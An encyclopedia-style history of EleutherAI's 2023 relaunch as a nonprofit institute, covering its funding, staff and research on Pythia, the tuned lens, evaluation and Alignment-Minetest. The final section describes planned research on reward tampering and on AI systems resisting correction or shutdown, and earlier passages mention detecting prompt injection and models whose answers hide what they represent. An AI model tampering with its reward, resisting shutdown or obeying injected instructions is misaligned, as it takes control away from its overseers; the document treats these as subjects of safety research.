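# EleutherAI's 2023 relaunch as a nonprofit research institute and its priorities

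## From volunteer Discord group to nonprofit institute, 2020 to March 2023

EleutherAI is an artificial intelligence research group that does most of its work in public, on the chat platform Discord. Volunteers ran it from July 2020. On 2 March 2023, the group announced on its blog that it was forming a nonprofit research institute under Stella Biderman, a long-standing contributor. The group also explained a change of direction in the post, *The View from 30,000 Feet* (2023). EleutherAI had become known for training large language models and giving them away, and the new EleutherAI Institute would put more of its effort into studying such models. The name EleutherAI still covers both the institute and the volunteer community around it.

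A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next piece of text. By predicting one piece after another, it can write and answer questions. The model stores what it learns in its weights, or parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who has the weights can run, inspect and alter the model, while customers using it through a company's service can only send text and read the replies. A model is open-weight if anyone can download its weights, and fully open if the developer also publishes the code and training text so that others can reproduce it. Interpretability research examines a model's internal workings to understand how it computes its answers. Alignment research seeks to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend.

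### The volunteer years

EleutherAI grew out of a proposal to replicate GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI described in 2020. OpenAI did not release the weights or training text, sold access through a commercial interface and gave Microsoft an exclusive licence. Connor Leahy, who had earlier tried to replicate the smaller GPT-2 using computing time from a Google research programme, suggested on a machine-learning Discord server that someone replicate GPT-3. The suggestion was "something of a joke", according to Leahy's account in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open source OpenAI's GPT-3*. Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao then set up their own server, which opened as LibreAI on 7 July 2020, according to a first-anniversary post (EleutherAI, 2021). The group soon renamed itself EleutherAI, after the ancient Greek word for liberty.

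Few of the early members came from academic machine learning. Most were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, according to *EleutherAI*, a paper by members about how the group worked (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022). Biderman later told a US Senate forum, in *EleutherAI on AI, Innovation, and the Open Source Ecosystem*, that the founders expected models like GPT-3 to be the future of the technology and thought OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-3 held back research on its limits and biases. They also argued, in EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*, that secrecy was futile as a safeguard because well-funded groups were already building similar models.

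OpenAI had not released its training text, so the volunteers assembled their own, called the Pile, and put it online on New Year's Day 2021. *The Pile* (2021) describes 825 gibibytes of English text from 22 sources, including scientific papers, web pages, books, film subtitles and computer code. On January 2, the group announced a deal with CoreWeave, a cryptocurrency miner that also rented out computing power. CoreWeave would lend the processors for a model of GPT-3's size, EleutherAI would publish the weights and thank the company prominently, and neither would pay the other.

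A worldwide shortage of processors delayed that project, so EleutherAI released smaller models first. GPT-Neo came out in March 2021, in versions of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. Its weights had been in storage for months because the members saw them as practice runs and did not expect anyone to care. GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, followed in June. EleutherAI eventually used the CoreWeave machines to train GPT-NeoX-20B, which has 20 billion parameters, and released the weights for free download on 9 February 2022. "We do this in our free time", the members wrote in EleutherAI's *Announcing GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), apologizing for the remaining bugs.

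Biderman told the Senate forum that each of these three releases was the largest open-source language model in the world when it appeared. Phang and colleagues claim only that each was the largest public English-language model of the GPT type. The narrower claim is safer for the earlier releases, because PanGu-α, a public model with 13 billion parameters, also dates from 2021. The broader claim is better supported for GPT-NeoX-20B. In *GPT-NeoX-20B*, Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022) list the public models of the same type that they knew of, and none exceeds 13 billion parameters. GPT-NeoX-20B was about a ninth the size of GPT-3, and it was still EleutherAI's largest model when the institute launched a year later.

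### The lull of 2022

After that release the group went quiet. EleutherAI's *Second Retrospective* (2023), an often joking history published on 26 March 2023, covers April to July 2022 under the heading "Identity crisis". Members sometimes wondered whether EleutherAI was over. Several leaders had gone to new employers, and those who remained were mostly busy with projects that other groups were organising. As activity fell, more people left because they wanted to be where the activity was, which reduced it further.

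Leahy and Black went to Conjecture, an alignment company in London that they founded with Gabriel Alfour. Conjecture (2022) announced itself in April as a venture-backed, for-profit firm whose founders and early staff were mostly EleutherAI alumni. It planned to keep its research private by default because it feared that some findings might do harm. EleutherAI worked in the open by default, with all but a few administrative channels open to anyone who joined the server. Gao, the third founder, joined OpenAI to work on alignment but kept taking part in EleutherAI's discussions. Ben Wang, one of the two developers of GPT-J, also went to OpenAI. Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, hired most of EleutherAI's text-to-image experts. They could still release their work openly there, but the research gradually moved off EleutherAI's server.

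CarperAI's departure is less clear. Louis Castricato set up the group in 2022 to work on reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that further trains an existing model to give answers people rate highly. In its October 2022 launch notice, CarperAI described itself as a lab within EleutherAI, its "parent org", and Phang and colleagues described it the same way that month. In the March 2023 announcement, EleutherAI counted it among three groups that had left to start their own organisations, along with Conjecture and MedARC, a medical AI group. CarperAI seems to have separated from EleutherAI gradually over some months.

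EleutherAI had three well-known models but could not keep its people, mostly because of money, according to the retrospective. Leahy had found that volunteers will not do dull work unless someone pays them, and compared running EleutherAI to herding very clever cats. Biderman also came to see that EleutherAI was teaching people skills that companies would pay hundreds of thousands of dollars a year for, then asking them to use those skills for free. In the announcement, EleutherAI said more mildly that most contributors could not keep up advanced research on top of a forty-hour week.

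These explanations come from insiders, who by March 2023 had a new institute to justify. In October 2022, Phang and colleagues described the same problem in individual projects, where volunteers joined with enthusiasm, lost interest, and delivered their share late or not at all. There was no formal membership, so anyone could drift away without resigning. Biderman also co-wrote that paper and was already working on her plan by then, so it is not quite independent evidence. But the departures themselves are on record, and the people who left went to employers that paid them.

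### Biderman's plan

Leahy had responded by building a company. Biderman had offers from companies as well, but thought it wrong to give up open-source work. She spent the summer of 2022 planning how to rebuild EleutherAI as a nonprofit.

Biderman first tried to bring research back to the server. Thousands of people had visited because they could watch researchers work there and talk to them. Once the research moved elsewhere, visitors and future contributors had less reason to come. She opened a channel for her own project on how models change during training, which became the Pythia models, and persuaded Aran Komatsuzaki and Katherine Crowson to run their projects on the server as well. She also helped current and former contributors find money to work for EleutherAI part-time. Stability AI, which had taken many of the image researchers, provided much of the support.

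The BigScience workshop, an international collaboration on open language models, brought new people to EleutherAI, though it had at first seemed to be drawing people away. Biderman spent much of 2022 on the workshop and met Hailey Schoelkopf and Colin Raffel there, who both became prominent in EleutherAI's projects. By March 2023, nearly a dozen people were writing papers on interpretability in the server's channels, so the shift in research was well under way before the institute announced it.

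Biderman told The NonProfit Times that a formal organisation could employ people full-time and take on longer projects than volunteers could. Shivanshu Purohit, EleutherAI's chief engineer, told the same paper that being a nonprofit suited the group's image better than being a business would, and allowed it to take money from firms such as Hugging Face and Stability AI.

### The announcement of March 2023

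Biderman became executive director and head of research, Curtis Huebner head of alignment, and Purohit head of engineering, according to the launch notice Biderman posted to Reddit's machine-learning forum as StellaAthena. More than twenty regular contributors were already working full-time, funded by donations and grants. EleutherAI's own history dates the incorporation only to "early 2023".

Leahy and Black stepped down as organisers, and with Gao at OpenAI, none of the three founders still ran EleutherAI day to day. Leahy wrote that he was handing "full control and responsibility" to friends he trusted, but he kept a seat on the board of directors. The other member EleutherAI named was Raffel, then at the University of North Carolina and the lead author of the paper on T5, an earlier Google language model. The NonProfit Times called the body a board of advisers, which would have much less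 power, but EleutherAI called it a "board of directors". Leahy's two roles were an odd pairing, since his company kept its research private by default while the institute promised to hide nothing.

EleutherAI said it had "no intention of restricting access or hiding our research from the public", and promised to keep the Discord server as it was. Biderman liked to compare EleutherAI to a research institute with open doors, where anyone could wander in, listen to a meeting and join the conversation. Phang and colleagues had complained of outsiders who took ideas from the public channels and published them without credit, but had decided that the benefits of openness outweighed this problem. They had also conceded that nobody could check every public conversation for information that might do harm.

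### What the institute said it would study

EleutherAI described its priorities several times that spring, in slightly different lists. In its announcement of 2 March, it named interpretability, alignment and the learning dynamics of large models, meaning how a model's abilities and habits form during training. For 2023 it promised more alignment and interpretability projects and a much larger part in the wider alignment community, a pledge it repeated in a cross-post on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write. On Reddit, Biderman told a broader machine-learning audience that research had shifted towards "interpretability, alignment, ethics, and evaluation". Her list omitted learning dynamics and added ethics and evaluation (testing what models can do). The retrospective of 26 March named the same three priorities as the announcement.

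The difference may reflect audience more than policy. EleutherAI already maintained the Evaluation Harness, a widely used piece of testing software, so evaluation was not a new interest. There is less evidence that ethics was a priority, since neither blog post lists it as one. Interpretability and alignment are the only two priorities that stay constant.

Biderman told a Reddit reader that EleutherAI's work on big language models was not over, but that it no longer thought training them almost exclusively was the best way to reach its goals. Eric Hallahan, another contributor, added in the same thread that EleutherAI would train a model when a research question needed one and nothing suitable existed, and that its new models would serve particular studies more than general use. The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* overstated the change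 when it reported that the researchers would turn to other areas "instead of developing new models".

EleutherAI's stated reason was that others had caught up. In February 2022, GPT-NeoX-20B was the largest language model that anyone could freely download. By the end of the year it was in a three-way tie for sixth, and the largest was as big as the original GPT-3. Other people had built what the founders had set out to make. Researchers no longer depended on EleutherAI for access to large models, so its members could get on with the studies they had wanted the models for.

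They added in the retrospective that "this was always the plan". Earlier documents support this claim for interpretability and learning dynamics. In 2021 EleutherAI wrote that an open GPT-3 was only a first step towards the research it wanted to do. Black and colleagues offered to share GPT-NeoX-20B's checkpoints, copies of the weights saved every 1,000 steps of training, so that outsiders could study how the model had learned. A year later EleutherAI had received no serious requests for them.

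The record on alignment is more mixed. EleutherAI stated in 2021 that safety research had always been a primary motive. Huebner, the new head of alignment, described it differently in *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*, posted on EleutherAI's blog on 3 May 2023. He wrote that many core members had thought the subject important at first, but that it "was not the primary focus" and mostly came up in discussion while they worked on other things. It later became so central for much of the leadership that all the previous founders left to work on it full-time elsewhere. The two statements are compatible, since a group can have a motive for years and do little about it. But the institute was promising to expand alignment research just after losing most of the people who had been doing it, and Huebner conceded that these losses had left EleutherAI poorly placed for any alignment work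 beyond interpretability.

In their place, Huebner's post offered criteria for choosing projects rather than a grand strategy, arguing that the field was too young for anyone to commit to one. Volunteers and partners had to be keen on the project. Either EleutherAI had to be better equipped for it than anyone else, or others had to be neglecting the problem. The leaders also had to believe that the project would not, on balance, raise the risk of an AI catastrophe, and they meant to apply this check even to projects devoted entirely to alignment.

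## Funding, staff and independence, 2023 to 2026

The institute needed donors to pay its researchers. At the launch, Biderman, posting on Reddit as StellaAthena, thanked six donors: Stability AI; Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models; CoreWeave and Lambda Labs, which rent out processors; Canva, which makes design software; and Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of the code-sharing site GitHub.

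### Company donors and the question of influence

Biderman gave no amounts and did not separate money from donated computing time, which cannot pay salaries. Other sources show what three of the six gave. CoreWeave provided processors, and Stability AI gave EleutherAI part of its computing cluster on Amazon's cloud, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Is EleutherAI Closely Following OpenAI’s Route?* Stability AI also gave money, as did Hugging Face. Purohit named both as funders in March 2023, and The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *How Philanthropy Built, Lost, and Could Reclaim the A.I. Race* (2025) still listed grants from both. It is unclear what Lambda Labs, Canva and Friedman gave. Analytics India Magazine also listed Google as a backer, though Biderman did not. EleutherAI had used Google's free research computing since its first months.

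On the day of the announcement, Kyle Wiggers of TechCrunch asked whether commercially motivated donors such as Stability AI and Hugging Face, which had both raised large sums of venture capital, might influence the research. Biderman answered that several sponsors protect a lab's independence better than one. Analytics India Magazine raised the same concern and also worried that a nonprofit short of money might follow the example of OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a company that could pay investors up to a hundred times what they put in.

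Biderman's argument is sound but incomplete. The institute had more backers than the volunteers, who had relied heavily on Stability AI in 2022, but one of its six donors could still have paid for most of the work. Without the amounts, outsiders could not tell how much the institute still depended on Stability AI.

The companies also had commercial reasons to support EleutherAI's work. Hugging Face needs models for people to share, and a firm that rents out processors gains when more people train and run their own models. If such donors had applied pressure, they would probably have pushed for more models and tools, which EleutherAI was inclined to release anyway. The donors had less to gain from interpretability and alignment, the two subjects the institute had promised to expand.

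### Money for safety research

Funders worried about the dangers of AI were an obvious alternative, but one had already turned EleutherAI down. While EleutherAI was still a volunteer group, Leahy applied on its behalf to the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce catastrophic risks. The fund declined because it considered most of the group's work to be capabilities research, which makes AI systems more powerful. It was interested, however, in paying some of the same people to do alignment research. Someone involved in the fund's decision later gave this account in an online forum.

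Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, had never assessed an application from EleutherAI. Some people around EleutherAI heard instead that Open Philanthropy had turned the group down because it did not want to fund alignment research at such an early, unsettled stage. The confusion may have arisen because an Open Philanthropy employee took part in the fund's evaluation.

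In November 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $2,642,273 over four years to support research by Nora Belrose, EleutherAI's head of interpretability, and to hire people to help her. Biderman recalled that she and Belrose had a "really easy experience" with the funder, spending about half an hour explaining their research agenda and another half hour on what they wanted to do next. She wrote that some people at Open Philanthropy were surprised to find that the two organisations had interests in common.

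The Long-Term Future Fund's refusal and Open Philanthropy's grant are consistent, because the Fund had objected to supporting EleutherAI as a whole, while Open Philanthropy supported one researcher's programme in a field it already considered useful for safety. By then EleutherAI also had interpretability papers to show a funder. The grant is therefore good evidence that the change of priorities opened a new source of money, but weaker evidence that safety funders had come to approve of training and releasing models. The four-year grant ends in late 2027, counting from the recommendation, and the interpretability team will then need a renewal or another funder.

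The Chronicle of Philanthropy also named Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder Pierre Omidyar, among the institute's funders, without giving an amount. Funding from Omidyar Network and Open Philanthropy made the institute less dependent on AI companies, though both funders draw on fortunes made in technology. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money. Omidyar Network bought a stake in the AI company Anthropic in 2024, saying it wanted to help maintain the company's ethical commitments. It has also opposed large AI companies, supporting antitrust suits against Google and helping petition California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company.

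### Computing time from the US government

A third kind of support came from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, which runs supercomputers for the US Department of Energy. Biderman announced in a Twitter thread, *INCITE 2023 Award*, that EleutherAI and its partners had won 5.94 million processor-hours on the laboratory's Summit supercomputer, equivalent to running about 680 of its V100 graphics processors continuously for a year. She wrote that EleutherAI's work was "incredibly compute-intensive" and that such grants allowed it to keep training models and publishing the results.

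EleutherAI had to share the computing time with other groups. Irina Rish led the INCITE project, and her page for it, *Scalable Foundation Models for Transferrable Generalist AI*, lists the other original collaborators as the Université de Montréal, the Jülich supercomputing centre in Germany, the open-data group LAION, the Tokyo Institute of Technology and IBM Research. Three more groups joined in 2023, including a Stanford research centre. The project aimed to make AI more general while keeping it safe and aligned with human values. It was therefore closer to EleutherAI's earlier work of training models than to the interpretability research that Open Philanthropy was paying for.

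Biderman told the Senate forum that EleutherAI, LAION and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, held the only major grant for advancing AI on the government's largest supercomputer. The award was actually for Summit, which was smaller than its neighbour Frontier. She said EleutherAI had helped the laboratory's staff get language-model training working on both. She called this access an exception and asked for more public money for AI computing. She said no American university had ever trained a language model with 20 billion parameters or more, while five academic institutions in France, China and the United Arab Emirates had. Public computing time is useful to a small institute partly because it comes without a commercial sponsor, but researchers have to compete for it and lose access when the award ends.

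### Income and the $100 million offer

Only rough figures are available for the institute's finances. The Chronicle of Philanthropy put its annual budget at under $3 million in February 2025. *Eleutherai Institute*, an online profile by Holdings, a company that sells accounting and banking services to nonprofits, lists revenue of $2.8 million and assets of $845,000. The profile dates the ruling on the institute's charitable tax status to November 2023, eight months after the announcement. Holdings is a secondary source that gives no year for the two sums and links to no tax return. Neither Holdings nor the Chronicle reports what the institute spent.

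The two accounts are at least compatible. If they describe roughly the same period, the assets would have covered a little over three months of a $3 million budget, and the interpretability grant would have supplied more than a fifth of that budget. Biderman's point about having several sponsors therefore matters in practice, because losing any large one would quickly affect the institute's finances.

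EleutherAI's budget also helps explain its research priorities. Biderman told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the institute no longer focused on building the largest open models because others were doing so with far higher budgets. Training GPT-3 had cost OpenAI $4.6 million in 2020, according to the Chronicle, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had spent about $6 million on training its chatbot. EleutherAI's entire budget was smaller than either amount. Donated processors could have narrowed the gap, as they had for GPT-NeoX-20B, but EleutherAI could no longer afford to compete to build the largest open model.

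A prominent venture capitalist, whom the Chronicle did not name, promised to raise $100 million for EleutherAI, more than thirty times its annual budget, if it gave up its charitable status. Biderman declined. She argued that society needs experts in AI who "don't have a vested financial interest in its commercial success". Foundations still kept asking her how they could be sure that EleutherAI would not "pull an OpenAI".

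EleutherAI's refusal of $100 million to remain a charity is the best evidence of independence in its record, though the investor's side of the story is missing. It answers the second of the 2023 worries better than the first. An organisation that turns down that much is unlikely to convert for a modest sum. But donors can still shape a charity's research by choosing which parts of it to fund, as Open Philanthropy openly did when it paid for Belrose's work. That grant is hard to call a distortion, because it supported one of the institute's stated priorities. But it gave interpretability four years of secure funding, which EleutherAI's other programmes may not have had.

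### Staff

EleutherAI announced in March 2023 that more than twenty regular contributors were "working full-time doing research". It did not specify in the announcement who employed them, and some contributors to its projects had jobs at companies or universities. The Decoder took the announcement to mean that twenty scientists could now work full-time for EleutherAI, which is a narrower claim than EleutherAI made.

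EleutherAI now says on its website that it has 15 full- and part-time staff, who work with about a dozen regular volunteers and outside collaborators. The earlier figure of twenty people may include researchers on other payrolls, so the difference does not show that the institute shrank.

EleutherAI's *Staff* page lists 13 people, two fewer than the reported total. Biderman is still listed, but the other two leaders from 2023, Huebner and Purohit, are not. The language-model team has seven people, including Quentin Anthony, head of high-performance computing, and maintains evaluation software, data, models and training code. Belrose leads the interpretability team, with David Johnston and Gonçalo Paulo. The other two are Aviya Skowron, head of policy and ethics, and Celia Ashbaugh, Biderman's assistant.

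The list has no head of alignment, the post Huebner held at the launch, and no separate alignment team. EleutherAI classes research on safeguards for open-weight models, and on misbehaviour such as deception, as interpretability. The three-person interpretability team is therefore formally responsible for most of the interpretability and alignment work the institute promised, while more than twice as many people work on language models and related tools. Formal teams only partly show who does what, because the institute is small and staff, volunteers and outside researchers share projects. Still, jobs are distributed more in line with EleutherAI's traditional strengths than the 2023 announcement might have suggested. Only one person works on policy, although Biderman told the Chronicle that this work had become more urgent under a Trump administration she expected to regulate AI lightly.

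EleutherAI still had trouble keeping people after it began paying them. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had hired away employees of the institute at three or four times their pay, but it did not say how many had left. The institute could pay people enough to live on, which the volunteer group could not, but not enough to keep those who mainly wanted to earn more. Ted Schmitt of the Allen Institute for AI, a much richer nonprofit with a $125 million endowment, described a similar problem. He said its engineers could almost certainly earn more at a large technology company, and that belief in the work "only goes so far" in keeping them.

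### Grants and training for outside researchers

The institute has also distributed over $1 million to community projects, according to its *Building the Global Research Community*, which does not give a period. That is a lot for an organisation with an annual budget of under $3 million. Some of it may be money that EleutherAI handled for others, since its support includes fiscal sponsorship, in which a registered charity receives and manages donations for a project that has no charitable status of its own. EleutherAI also offers grants, computing time and technical help.

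The groups it features include the Data Provenance Initiative, whose volunteers trace where AI training data came from and on what terms people may use it, and UniverseTBD, which builds AI tools for astrophysicists. EleutherAI, Hugging Face and the University of Edinburgh also co-founded the EvalEval Coalition, a network of researchers working on better ways to test AI systems. Hugging Face was also an EleutherAI donor. EleutherAI says it wants the groups it helps to set their own agendas and eventually become independent. Spin-offs had weakened the volunteer group in 2022, but the institute now treats creating new organisations as part of its purpose.

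Newcomers now have a more formal way to get involved than they did at the launch. In March 2023, a Reddit user just starting in machine learning asked whether beginners could help. Biderman said "Definitely!" and told the user to join the Discord server and introduce themselves. Anyone can still join, but EleutherAI now describes the server as a place for researchers and asks people learning about the field mainly to watch.

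EleutherAI runs the Summer of Open AI Research, a five-week online programme for people with little research experience. Staff and experienced community members supervise participants on open research projects. Biderman wrote about the programme on EleutherAI's blog in July 2025, and a retrospective followed in May 2026. The institute says it has more than 150 community researchers and more than 200 active members a month, spread over thirty countries. The dozen or so regular volunteers it mentions elsewhere are presumably the core of this group.

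## Research on the stated priorities, from Pythia to 2026

The institute's first results came from work that began before it existed. EleutherAI released the Pythia models on 16 December 2022, and within a week two papers had cited them, according to EleutherAI's retrospective. Contributors had started work on the tuned lens, an interpretability tool, in early 2022. Papers on both came out in spring 2023, giving the institute early results on interpretability and learning dynamics. Alignment research moved more slowly, and the project that EleutherAI described in most detail in 2023 seems never to have reached its main experiment.

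### Pythia

*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. The team trained one model of each size on the Pile and another on a copy without near-duplicate documents. All eight models in each set were trained on the same text in the same order. Each training run covered about 300 billion tokens, which are words or word fragments. Stability AI supplied the processors.

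The team saved each Pythia model 154 times: once before training, ten times in the first 512 steps, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. By the team's count, GPT-Neo had the next most checkpoints of the public model families they compared, with at least 30 per model. EleutherAI also published a tool for looking up the exact text a model saw at each step.

Checkpoints saved during training let researchers find roughly when an ability or a bias first appears, which they can't do with the finished model alone. Researchers can then see what text the model had been trained on by that point, and check whether larger models acquired the ability or bias at the same point. They can also go back to a checkpoint, change the remaining text and resume training. If the new model behaves differently, the changed text is the likely cause.

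EleutherAI's retrospective gives the sizes of these models as 19 million to 13 billion parameters, while the paper gives 70 million to 12 billion. EleutherAI renamed the models in January 2023 to reflect their total parameters, according to *Pythia-70M*, its information page for the smallest model, but the retrospective, published that March, kept the old names. The smallest model has 70.4 million parameters in total but only 18.9 million outside the tables that convert between tokens and the model's internal numbers, which is why it was called "19M". The old name "13B" matches neither count, since the largest model has 11.8 billion parameters in total and 11.3 billion outside the tables.

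The first of the paper's three case studies was on memorisation. The researchers expected models to memorise more of the text they met late in training. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of each training sequence and counted the sequence as memorised if the model produced the next 32 exactly. In the 12-billion-parameter model, memorised sequences appeared at a nearly constant rate throughout training. A Poisson process, the standard description of independent events with a steady average rate, fitted the counts very well. A developer therefore cannot stop a model memorising private text by moving that text to the start or end of training. Biderman and colleagues still suggested putting it at the start, so that the developer might notice the problem before the run finished. They chose the 32-token test largely arbitrarily, because trying all the reasonable alternatives would have taken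 about as much computing as retraining the models.

The gender-bias study resumed training from a point 7% before the end for models of four sizes, after replacing masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones. For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the team also tried this with the last 21%. On WinoBias, which tests whether a model matches occupations with stereotypical pronouns, models of every size made fewer stereotyped choices, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model came to favour the anti-stereotypical answer. Scores also fell on CrowS-Pairs, which compares how likely a model finds a stereotyping sentence and a less stereotyped version of it. Performance on a separate language test barely changed. Since only the pronouns differed, this is good evidence that they affect the measured bias, though the 6.9-billion-parameter model's overshoot suggests that the swap is more useful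 for studying bias than for correcting it.

The third study tested whether models do better on terms that appear more often in their training data. The researchers gave the models arithmetic problems and trivia questions, then counted how often the relevant numbers or names had appeared in the text each checkpoint had seen. After 65,000 steps, 45% of the way through training, accuracy began to rise with frequency in models of 2.8 billion parameters or more. Smaller models mostly lacked the pattern, and those under a billion parameters rarely answered correctly. In multiplication, the accuracy gap between the most common tenth of numbers and the rarest tenth kept widening. This evidence is weaker than that from the pronoun experiment because it is only a correlation. Small numbers, for instance, are probably both more common in text and easier to multiply.

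Each of the original models came from a single training run, so chance could have shaped any of these results. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training five small models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, nine more times each. Each new run used a different random seed, the number that determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training text. The 45 new runs produced about 7,000 checkpoints and, with the five original runs, brought the total to 50.

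Training was mostly stable. Models began to answer better than chance at around step 1,000, regardless of size or seed. Only two runs, both of 410-million-parameter models, ended with unusual scores, and both had sudden jumps in prediction error during training. Individual answers varied more than average scores did, so two models with nearly the same score could disagree on many questions. On two science tests, agreement between seeds settled at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

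van der Wal and colleagues also suspected that large swings in gender-bias scores came from unreliable tests more than from real differences between models. CrowS-Pairs was one of those tests, which weakens that half of the pronoun experiment. They did not have the computing power to repeat the larger models, so PolyPythias cannot settle whether the frequency effect, which needed at least 2.8 billion parameters, would appear again with another seed. Hailey Schoelkopf, who had helped lead the original project, was at Anthropic by the time this paper came out.

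### Interpretability

The tuned lens is used to study how a model's prediction develops as it processes one piece of text, rather than over months of training. Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. For each position in the text, the model holds a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and each layer adds an update to it. After the last layer, a fixed set of weights converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

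In 2020 the blogger nostalgebraist applied this last conversion early, to the hidden state partway through the model's layers. This method, the logit lens, in effect assumes that the remaining layers add nothing. It worked reasonably well on GPT-2 but failed on several later models. For BLOOM and a small OPT model, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often just the most recent word of the input.

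Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, traced the trouble to two causes. The remaining layers do add something on average, so leaving them out shifts the result. Different layers also represent the same information in different ways, so a conversion made for the last layer can misread an earlier one. The tuned lens corrects for both with a small learned map for each layer:

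TunedLens(*h*) = LogitLens(*Ah* + *b*)

Here *h* is the hidden state at the chosen layer. The matrix *A* translates it into the form the last layer uses, and the list of numbers *b* stands in for the average contribution of the skipped layers. To find *A* and *b*, researchers keep the model's weights fixed, run ordinary text through it, and adjust both until the early prediction is as close as possible to the model's final one. They match the final prediction instead of the correct next word so that training does not push *A* and *b* to capture information the model lacks. Doing this for every layer gives a series of predictions that usually converge smoothly on the final one.

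The tuned lens predicted better than the logit lens across all the model families that Belrose and colleagues tried, and it was much less biased. At most layers of GPT-Neo's 2.7-billion-parameter version, the logit lens systematically put too much probability on some words, a bias of 4 to 5 bits on the paper's measure. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia's 160-million and 12-billion-parameter models differed by only 0.0068 bits. The series of guesses also let Belrose and colleagues detect prompt injection (instructions hidden in a text to take over a model), often with near-perfect accuracy.

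A lens of this kind shows at which layer a prediction changes, but not what computation changed it. To check that the lens was picking up information the model uses, the researchers removed the parts of the hidden state that most affected the lens's predictions. The model's own output tended to change a good deal too.

Belrose's work then broadened into eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model internally represents as true when its answers may not reflect it. Later papers on EleutherAI's site include *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Features are recurring patterns in a model's hidden states, ideally ones that correspond to something a person can name. Researchers often look for them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each hidden state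 as a combination of a few features from a very long list. The lists are too long for people to label by hand, so the team automated the labeling.

The same team later found that these lists of features depend on the random seed used in training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) trained autoencoders on the same model and data, changing only the seed. With a list of 131,000 features for part of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were common to different seeds. A clear explanation of one feature may still be right, but the list as a whole cannot be the only correct inventory of what the model uses. The result is useful for a team with four years of Open Philanthropy funding for interpretability, even though it counts against a popular tool that the team had built on.

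### Evaluation

Researchers also need a consistent way to compare models, which the Evaluation Harness is meant to provide. For a multiple-choice question, it can place each possible answer after the question and calculate the probability the model assigns to that text, rather than asking the model to pick an option.

The Harness adds up the log-probabilities of each answer's tokens and picks the answer with the highest total. A log-probability of 0 means certainty, and more negative numbers mean less likely text. Each extra token usually lowers the total, so this method favours short answers.

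Suppose one answer is 5 bytes long (a byte is roughly one English letter) and has a total of −6, while another is 20 bytes long and has a total of −10. The short answer has the higher total, but the long answer scores higher per byte (−10 ÷ 20 = −0.5, compared with −6 ÷ 5 = −1.2). If the long answer is correct, the same model gets the question wrong by raw total and right by score per byte.

When OpenAI tested GPT-3, it mostly divided each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. EleutherAI explains that the Harness does not report this score because models split text into tokens differently, so two models could get different scores for assigning the same probability to the same answer. The Harness instead reports accuracy based on raw log-probabilities as "acc" and accuracy after dividing by the number of bytes as "acc_norm". *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation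 of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) also discusses this choice. *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, found that dividing by length often over-corrects and favours long answers. It proposes an alternative that makes an explicit assumption about typical answer length.

EleutherAI had learned how much the scoring method matters while testing GPT-NeoX-20B in early 2022. MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions, labels its answers with letters, and the recommended method compares the probabilities of the letters. When EleutherAI instead compared the probabilities of the answers themselves ("Branch of the thyrocervical trunk" rather than "C"), scores rose about as much as they would if a model grew from 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters. The retrospective gives no table for this finding, so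 the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But even a fraction of it would make MMLU scores useless for comparing results between papers that used different methods.

The EvalEval Coalition, which EleutherAI announced on its website in June 2025, extends this work from software to the wider question of what tests measure.

### Alignment-Minetest

EleutherAI's alignment plan was to study how a system trained by reinforcement might tamper with its own reward. Such a system learns to act so as to collect reward. The machinery that calculates the reward is part of the same world as the system, although textbook diagrams place it out of reach, so a capable system might seize control of it instead of doing its task. EleutherAI chose Minetest, an open-source game engine similar to Minecraft, as a setting where researchers could watch for this. The project's web page, *Alignment MineTest*, adds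 a second aim, which is to demonstrate failures of corrigibility, where a system resists its operators' attempts to correct it or shut it down, and to find ways to prevent them.

By July 2023, Huebner and colleagues had built Minetester, an open version of the game in which AI agents could act and receive rewards. They trained a small agent to break wood. Standard methods failed at first because the agent moved erratically and almost never earned a reward. The team therefore kept its digging action always on, limited its movements and gave it extra reward for being near trees.

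The researchers then tried to work out how the agent's network operated. The agent turned towards trees, and reversed direction when they showed it a mirror image. It still turned towards trees at night, when they looked brighter than their surroundings, so it was not simply steering by light and dark. The researchers found individual neurons that responded to trees, but EleutherAI reported that they "were not able to fully understand it". Studying reward tampering was still a long-term goal.

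The public record of the project mostly ends there. EleutherAI's blog lists no posts about Minetest after July 2023, and the project's web page has not changed since that October. Huebner's next post, in October 2024, was about outside evaluation of risks in training data. The project produced an open testing environment and a partial account of one simple agent, but no known published experiment on reward tampering. The agent was far too limited for such an experiment. This was the clearest shortfall against the 2023 plans, although Huebner had presented the project as a long-term effort and had said that EleutherAI would change direction as it learned more.

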